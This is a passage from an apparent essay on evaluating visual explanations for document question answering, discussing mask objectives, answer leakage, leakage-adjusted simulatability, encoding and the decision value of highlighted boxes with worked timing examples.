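where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the page and $H(Y\mid X\odot M)$ is the uncertainty left after seeing the masked page. The mask can't affect $H(Y)$, so only the remaining uncertainty matters. They approximate it by the cross-entropy, which penalises the model for giving the correct answer a low probability. For the hiding term, they tried to estimate the mutual information but got poor results. They replaced it with penalties on the total size of the mask and on abrupt changes between neighbouring areas.

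These substitutions change what "sufficient" means. Mutual information measures everything an ideal reader could infer from the masked page, whereas cross-entropy depends on how well one model, Pix2Struct, reads it. Training therefore optimizes the masks to be sufficient for Pix2Struct, and no part of the formula represents a person.

The researchers tested what each requirement contributed.

| What training required of the mask | Accuracy | ANLS | Share of page visible |
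|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 0.51 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Sufficient and small | 0.19 | 0.36 | 2% |
| Sufficient, small and similar to ColPali's relevance map | 0.38 | 0.54 | 23% |

When training required only sufficiency, the mask left the whole page visible, which is enough for any reader but explains nothing. When training also required a small mask, it shrank to 2% of the page, mostly the answer text. Even the model often couldn't answer from these masks, and it got only 19% of the test questions exactly right. Matching the mask to a map from ColPali, a model for searching page images, restored the surrounding context. But ColPali marks what is relevant to the question, and nobody had checked whether people could use the extra context.

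A wider mask did not always help the model either. The delivery point on one form is "phipps bend". The version trained to make small masks misread this as "philips bank", which is close, while the version with more context misread it as "shipping pound".

The collapse is a problem because a reader can copy an answer without any reason to believe it. On the page with the $180,000 total, the model gave the right answer with every mask that Souibgui and colleagues tried except Grad-CAM's. This is weak evidence for the masks because the model reads out any number left visible. Suppose the page lists goods at $150,000, shipping at $30,000 and a total of $180,000 (the first two amounts are invented). A person who sees only part of the page, much like the model, may copy whichever amount is visible without knowing whether it is the total.

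| Visible text | Likely reply | Correct? | Can the reader tell that it is the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180,000 | $180,000 | Yes | No |
| $30,000 | $30,000 | No | No |
| Total: $180,000 | $180,000 | Yes | Yes |
| All three amounts with their labels | $180,000 | Yes | Yes, and the sum confirms it |

Three of these masks would have a recovery rate of 100%, including the one that shows only $180,000. But someone who sees only $180,000 has no better grounds for accepting the reply than someone who sees only $30,000. The number is enough to recover the answer, but to check it the reader also needs the word "Total", and perhaps the other amounts.

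### When the explanation gives the answer away

CoExVQA's recovery test hid the model's answer, but on most pages where the model was right, the words of that answer were still visible in the red box. Finding them took some work, because the boxes for right answers averaged 12.9 times the area of the answer and could include other words. Even so, finding the answer in the box is much easier than answering from the page.

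On many pages, then, hiding the model's answer left the answer itself in plain sight while removing the chance to catch a misread digit.

Researchers who study written explanations have a way to allow for leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured how well an observer could predict a model's output $\hat y$ from the input $x$ and the explanation $e$. They first sorted the explanations by whether the observer could predict the output from the explanation alone, with the input hidden. If so, the explanation counted as leaking. Within each group, they then compared the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation:

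$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=0}^{1}\bigl[\text{Acc}_k(\hat y\mid x,e) - \text{Acc}_k(\hat y\mid x)\bigr],$$

where $k$ is 1 for leaking explanations and 0 for the rest. Each group counts for half of the score, however many explanations it contains, so a method can't do well just by leaking most of the time.

The adjustment can reverse a result. On a task that involves judging how two sentences are logically related, one method's explanations let the observer predict 93.7% of the model's outputs, but the adjusted score was −15.8 percentage points. The explanations that did not leak the model's output tended to mislead the observer. Human-written explanations scored 4.3 points on the same task and 14.7 on common-sense questions.

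The observer was usually another language model. When the researchers acted as the observer on 600 examples, their results agreed only moderately with the model's. The rank correlation was 0.53 for leakage and 0.29 for whether the explanation had helped, so the model's scores are a rough guide to what people would do.

Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault. They estimate that people's own explanations leaked about 85% of the time on the common-sense questions and 97% on the sentence task. A good reason for an answer often makes the answer obvious. However, crowd workers' ratings were more closely related to leakage than to anything else the researchers measured, which is another reason to be careful with ratings.

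Adapting this method to documents would take three groups of people. One would see the plain page, one the page with its box, and one only the box. The third group's replies would show which boxes leak the answer. Researchers could then compare the first two groups separately for boxes that leak the answer and boxes that don't, scoring replies against the correct answer instead of the model's output.

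An explanation can also leak the answer through the choice of what to highlight. For example, a system for yes-or-no questions could highlight the top margin for "yes" and the bottom margin for "no". Both margins are blank, but anyone who learns the pattern could recover every answer. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (2024), Aahlad Puli, Nhi Nguyen and Rajesh Ranganath call this encoding, which they define as occurring when the selection carries information about the label beyond what the selected values provide.

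DocVXQA's objective doesn't prevent the mask from encoding the answer in its position, because a masked page shows which parts are hidden, and $I(X\odot M;Y)$ includes that information. The risk is greatest when there are few possible answers, since a mask's position could encode "yes" far more easily than "Vanderbilt University". Testing with humans gives some protection, because a person new to the system would miss a code that another model could learn.

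A high recovery rate is a problem when the viewer isn't allowed to see the answer. *Selective Disclosure* (2026) describes how a document system can expose sensitive information through its visual explanations even when it withholds the text of the answer. For instance, an employee who asks for a colleague's salary might get no written answer but see the figure highlighted. The paper proposes masking restricted lines in the explanation according to the viewer's role, and reports that this greatly reduces leakage and keeps the explanations interpretable.

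The employee, like a participant in an explanation-only test, sees the box but not the answer. If the employee could recover 88% of the withheld salaries, the company would call it a security failure. So we can't judge whether a recovery rate is good or bad until we specify who is reading the page and what they should be able to do.

### What an explanation is worth to a decision

Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose to value explanations by how much they improve decisions. A researcher has to specify the available actions, the facts the person is unsure about and a payoff for each combination. In one example, a doctor decides whether to perform an invasive biopsy. A biopsy scores 0 if the patient has the disease and −100 if not, and doing no biopsy scores −10 either way. If the doctor thinks the disease has probability $p$, a biopsy is the better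 choice when

$$-100(1-p) > -10, \qquad\text{that is, } p > 0.9.$$

An explanation that moved the doctor from 50% to 80% certainty would be informative but useless for this decision, because the doctor would still not perform the biopsy. The same framework covers recourse. A loan applicant's utility depends on how close a changed application comes to the result they want.

For a document, the decision value of an explanation can be written as

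$$V = E[u \mid \text{page and explanation}] - E[u \mid \text{page alone}],$$

where $u$ is the payoff and $E$ denotes the average over many questions. Hullman and colleagues measure the value for real users in a similar way, but show the model's prediction to both groups. Leaving it out for both gives the version that matches an explanation-only test. The value can be negative if the explanation misleads people.

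They also prove that an ideal agent who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation. A system computes the explanation from those two things, so the agent could work it out too. In CoExVQA, the box would be useless to someone who could read every page instantly and perfectly, so it could only help people because they can't.

Hullman and colleagues describe two such limits. Some people form poor beliefs from the raw input, and an explanation may help them form better ones with less effort. Others have good beliefs but don't act on them consistently, and an explanation may help them judge whether to accept the prediction. In both cases, people need to relate the explanation to something they already know. The crowd workers who couldn't identify birds lacked the knowledge to do this, but almost anyone knows enough to read a number in a box.

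Hullman and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld on this point, arguing that an explanation can help without directly containing information about the right answer, as long as it connects with what the person knows. The disagreement looks small, since Fok and Weld also think that checking requires knowledge of the task and that explanations can make checking easier to varying degrees. For documents, the disagreement matters little in practice.

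Before running a user study, researchers can estimate how much room there is for improvement. In a house-price example, Hullman and colleagues calculate that knowing three features of a house would reduce an ideal agent's average error by 24.2 percentage points. If the agent already had a person's estimate of the price, the features would reduce its error by only 9 points, so an explanation could add little to what the person already knows.

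For accuracy, Fok and Weld give a simple formula for the best case, in which a person accepts every right answer from the AI, rejects every wrong one and then works alone. If the AI's accuracy is $a$ and the person's is $h$, the team's accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)h.$$

CoExVQA's accuracy on DocVQA is 0.34, and people answer 94.36% of the questions correctly from the plain page. With these values, the formula gives an accuracy of 96.3%, a gain of about two points. The true gain could be smaller, because the formula assumes that people do equally well on the questions that the AI gets wrong. The box would therefore have to save time to be of much use on single pages.

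### An example with time

Suppose that a clerk needs 8 seconds to check a box and 40 seconds to read a page and find the answer. Both numbers are invented. A share $g$ of the boxes is good, meaning that the box contains the answer and enough context to confirm it. The clerk checks the box first and reads the page only if the box is bad. If the clerk always spots bad boxes, the average time per question is

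$$8 + 40(1-g).$$

This is less than 40 seconds when $g$ is greater than 8/40, or 0.2. CoExVQA's accuracy can serve as a rough estimate of its $g$. On invoices, where accuracy is 0.61, checking first takes 23.6 seconds on average and saves 16.4. Even on DocVQA, where accuracy is 0.34 and about two boxes in three are wrong, checking first takes 34.4 seconds and saves 5.6. Both savings depend on people spotting the wrong boxes.

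Now suppose that the clerk accepts a share $m$ of the bad boxes and copies a wrong answer. Accepting them saves the 40 seconds of reading, but someone has to put the mistake right later. If that costs the equivalent of 200 seconds (also invented), the average gain over reading every page is

$$G = 40g - 8 - 160(1-g)m.$$

The 160 is the time lost to a mistake, in seconds, minus the 40 seconds the clerk saved by not reading the page. The table gives the gain in seconds per question, where a negative number means the clerk would do better to ignore the boxes.

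| Share of bad boxes accepted | Gain when 61% of boxes are good | Gain when 34% of boxes are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.4 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 13.3 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 10.2 | −5.0 |
| 25% | 0.8 | −20.8 |
| 50% | −14.8 | −47.2 |

When most boxes are good, the clerk can accept about a quarter of the bad ones before the gain disappears. When only 34% are good, the gain disappears if the clerk accepts one bad box in 19. CoExVQA's participants accepted 9% of wrong answers in the judging task, while people in several other experiments accepted about half. That difference matters more here than any plausible change in how well people copy from a good box.

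A study that recorded only speed would miss the harm of accepting bad boxes and make a careless clerk look better than a careful one. When 34% of the boxes are good, a clerk who accepts half of the bad ones spends 21.2 seconds per question, compared with 34.4 for a clerk who catches them all.

Recovery is necessary for saving time in this example. If no box ever contained the answer, the clerk would lose 8 seconds on every question. But recovery isn't enough. Everyone could recover the answer from a box around the entire page, but checking it would take 40 seconds, so it would save no time. A tight box around a bare number allows quick recovery, but if the clerk can't tell good boxes from bad ones, the mistakes can outweigh the time saved.

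The calculation changes when the model's answer is on the screen, because the clerk can also accept it without looking at anything. An explanation may then be useful even if nobody can recover the right answer from it, as when an empty box exposes a made-up total. Suppose that the box is good exactly when the answer is right and that the clerk catches every error. Checking takes $8 + 40(1-a)$ seconds on average, while accepting everything costs $200(1-a)$. Checking is better only if

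$$1-a > \frac{8}{160} = 0.05.$$

If the model is wrong less than 5% of the time, as the best current models are on DocVQA, looking at the box takes more time than it saves. If a mistake wastes 2,000 seconds instead of 200, as a wrong payment easily might, checking saves time as long as the error rate is above about 0.4%.
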